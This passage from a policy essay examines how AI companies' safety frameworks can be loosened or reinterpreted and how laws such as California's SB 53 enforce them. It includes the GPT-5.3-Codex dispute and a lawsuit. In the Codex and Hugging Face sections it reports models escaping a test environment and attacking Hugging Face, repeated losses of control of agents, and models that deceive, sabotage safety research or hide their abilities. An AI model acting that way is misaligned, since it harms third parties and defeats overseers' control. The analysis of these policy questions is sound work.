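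Other studies suggest that this penalty is easy to avoid. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a president loses less support if he says new information changed his mind. AI companies can nearly always say this, often truthfully, because they learn about each model as they test it. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined real crises in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and found that leaders usually avoid unambiguous threats, and that the public cares more about the policy itself than about consistency. In a Pew poll taken from August 29 to September 1, 2013, around the time Obama decided to ask Congress, 48% of Americans opposed the strikes he had threatened on Syria and 29% supported them. A company's investors may also prefer that it break a promise to stop.

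### Version histories and waiting periods

Publishing a dated history of a framework makes quiet edits harder. Anthropic's critics could object to its narrower security standard in May 2025 because the company had logged the change. A California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), now similarly requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer could therefore loosen a red line on the day it releases a model and explain why four weeks later.

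A version history works only if somebody reads it, and experience at medical journals shows that people seldom compare a study's plan with what the researchers did. It also records only changes to the wording, so it would not show that a company had kept the text but begun to interpret it more leniently.

A waiting period would deal with edits made under pressure. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in congressional pay can't take effect until after the next election, so members can't vote themselves an immediate raise. A company could similarly apply looser wording only to models it starts training after the change. If it found a real mistake in its framework, it would have to follow the old rule for one more model or ask an outside body for an exception.

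### Reviewers and judges

Outside reviewers can object to a generous interpretation of a red line as well as to a rewording of it, provided they can see the evidence and publish their conclusions. California law doesn't require developers to give them much of a role. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties and report how far they were involved, so a company that used none could apparently comply by saying so. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may" seek input from external experts.

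Who chooses and pays an auditor can affect what the auditor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. An auditor chosen and paid by an AI company would have a similar motive to report that a model near a capability threshold falls just short of it.

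An outside judge would have more power than a reviewer, because the company could not overrule the judge's decision. Drug companies run their own trials, but the US Food and Drug Administration decides whether the results justify selling the drug. No comparable body approves AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models beforehand but can't block their release.

An outside judge would stop a company from ruling on its own case, but would face the same ambiguous evidence, such as biology tests that nearly every model passes. Unclear results would stop the company if it had to show that its model was below the threshold, but would let it carry on if the judge had to show that the model was above it. The people who write the rule therefore need to decide in advance who has the burden of proof, just as bettors need a default outcome. They also need to find judges who understand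 the models well enough and don't expect to work for the company later.

### Staff

Employees may see a company reinterpret its rules before outsiders can, but they can lose a great deal by saying so. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth as a result. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares.

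SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law. Because the law requires a company to follow its own framework, crossing a red line in that framework could count as a violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that employers must also maintain anonymous reporting channels. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

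Contractors who test models may have less protection than the staff they work beside. The law uses the term "covered employee", and legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The Future of Privacy Forum nevertheless lists contractors among the people protected.

Employees who are protected from retaliation may still not want a pause, because many own shares in the company and they may be loyal to its leaders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. A whistleblower also needs a clear rule to point to, since a report that managers chose the more convenient of two plausible readings is easy to dismiss.

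### What SB 53 made binding

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

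The company defines its own capability thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, but the law requires it to follow them until it changes them. An analysis for the California Legislature puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, and a company's failure to comply with its own framework counts as a violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California State Assembly.

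### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under this rule began within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, and that it was applying the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

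*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards on models with High cybersecurity capability, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, and argued that the company had broken its framework and therefore the law.

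OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, it had said that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it had High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

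| Model | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity capability, no long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |
| High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

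That last objection is hard to answer. OpenAI may have always intended this reading, and a model that can't work alone for long is probably less able to act against its developer. But OpenAI published the clarification alongside the model that benefited from it, so readers can't tell whether it had always held this view or adopted it to excuse the model. Also, when OpenAI couldn't be sure about the model's hacking ability, it assumed the worse case, but when it couldn't measure autonomy definitively, it accepted indirect evidence that the model fell short.

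SB 53 excuses some false or misleading statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still be in violation. A court's interpretation of an ambiguous framework is less certain, because judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it but tend to read an unclear penal rule in favor of the accused.

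The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California has not announced a penalty or a ruling on the complaint, so nobody knows whether a court would accept OpenAI's reading.

A company could prevent disputes over an unclear rule by promising to follow the stricter reading until it amends the rule. This would also give it a reason to write clearly, because any vagueness would count against it.

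### A second framework, and a lawsuit

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as the framework that SB 53 requires. The new framework's highest tier for hacking repeats the definition of Critical from the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, but it doesn't require OpenAI to halt development at that tier. If the remaining risk is too high, the model "is not deployed" until OpenAI has added enough safeguards.

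If only the new document counts as OpenAI's legal framework, the company's promise to halt development is still voluntary. A court might consider both documents, since OpenAI says that together they describe its practices. But a law that lets companies choose their own rules gives them a reason to put the demanding ones in a separate document.

The Midas Project has since accused OpenAI of breaking the new framework as well. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework sets out risk tiers for hacking, weapons and loss of control, and also covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI then released two versions of GPT-5.6, and later GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. The company said it was confident that it complied. In the framework, OpenAI promises to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable",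 which may give it a defense. But SB 53 also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a model, and the Midas Project says OpenAI published none for loss of control.

California's SB 53 was of little use when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that, according to the state, the attack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report deception by a model, but only if it undermines their controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed several of these categories to cases of actual harm while considering the bill.

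California turned to older laws instead, and on November 16 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants money and a court order to stop the risky testing, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

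If the state wins, companies will have to be more careful about what they tell the public, even in documents that SB 53 doesn't cover. They may respond by promising less. Investigators also need evidence that only the company has. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with mostly public information and heavily edited messages.

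### Whose threshold do the laws enforce?

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power.

| Law | Dates | What large developers must do | Maximum penalty | Who sets the capability threshold |
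|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | The company |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The company |
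| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | Publish and follow a framework; hire an independent auditor every year | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The company |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company, but the Commission can challenge its assessment |

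The Illinois audit is the main new restraint in the American laws. According to Wilson Sonsini, it checks whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also mentions rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. An auditor could have objected to OpenAI's reading of "in conjunction with". But the developer hires the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did, and the auditor cannot decide that the threshold itself is too high.

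Third Way explains that the EU applies its strictest rules to models above a fixed threshold of computing power and can add other models based on their capabilities. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice still define their own risk tiers. But the Commission can evaluate a model itself, demand changes and restrict sales, so a company's interpretation of its own red line is not necessarily final.

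The penalties differ even more. In the earlier example, the company gained $400 million by carrying on while its rival did the same. California would have to prove more than 400 violations at the maximum fine to outweigh that gain. If the company had worldwide sales of $20 billion, the EU could fine it up to $600 million. That fine alone would deter the company only if it thought the chance of receiving the full amount was above two in three, though it may also fear lawsuits and bad publicity.

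Legislators considered stricter rules. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever its developer's framework said. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 but removed it when amending the law. "Unreasonable" is vague, but a court would have decided what it meant, rather than the developer. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and a later California bill, told Pho that the governor should have signed SB 1047.

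AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the narrower approach of the present laws, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A threshold written into law in 2024 might by now cover harmless models or rely on tests that are no longer informative.

### When a company should be able to move the line

A company that writes a red line doesn't know what the danger will look like or which tests will detect it, whereas Ulysses knew where the Sirens were and when he would be safely past them. If the company can never change the line, it may have to stop work on a harmless model, or it may continue with a dangerous one because the old wording doesn't cover it. Obama might have stuck more strictly to his red line by bombing Syria at once, but Syria might then have kept most of its chemical weapons.

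Economists faced a similar choice after Kydland and Prescott's work. A central bank that follows a strict rule against inflation is believable but may do great damage in an unusual crisis. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann showed that a government can do better by making the bank independent but keeping the power to overrule it, with a penalty for doing so. If the penalty is large enough, the government will overrule the bank only in extreme circumstances.

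A red line could work the same way. The company could tighten it at any time, but could loosen it only after publishing its reasons, waiting several months and persuading an outside body with no financial interest in the model. These conditions would hinder a company that wanted to release a model next week much more than one that had found a real error in its red line.

The other main argument against a rigid line is that a company that stops alone may change little. Suppose its closest rival is two months behind. If the company halts for six months, the rival will reach the same capability after two, so the halt delays the capability's arrival by two months at most. Meanwhile, the company loses customers and perhaps its influence over the industry. The pause still prevents any accident its own model would have caused during that time, and it gives governments a public warning. Some companies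 have tried to address the problem by writing exceptions for competitors' behavior into their frameworks, but a law covering every competitor would address it more directly.

In the invented example, such a law would help both companies, because each earns $800 million if both stop and $600 million if neither does. A company may therefore sincerely ask for a law that would force it to do what it won't do alone, though it may also want to burden its rivals. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people try only to bind others, never themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Forlini reports that the next month Altman called for federal regulation and for government help arranging a treaty with China to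 slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both support a federal bill on AI, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November.
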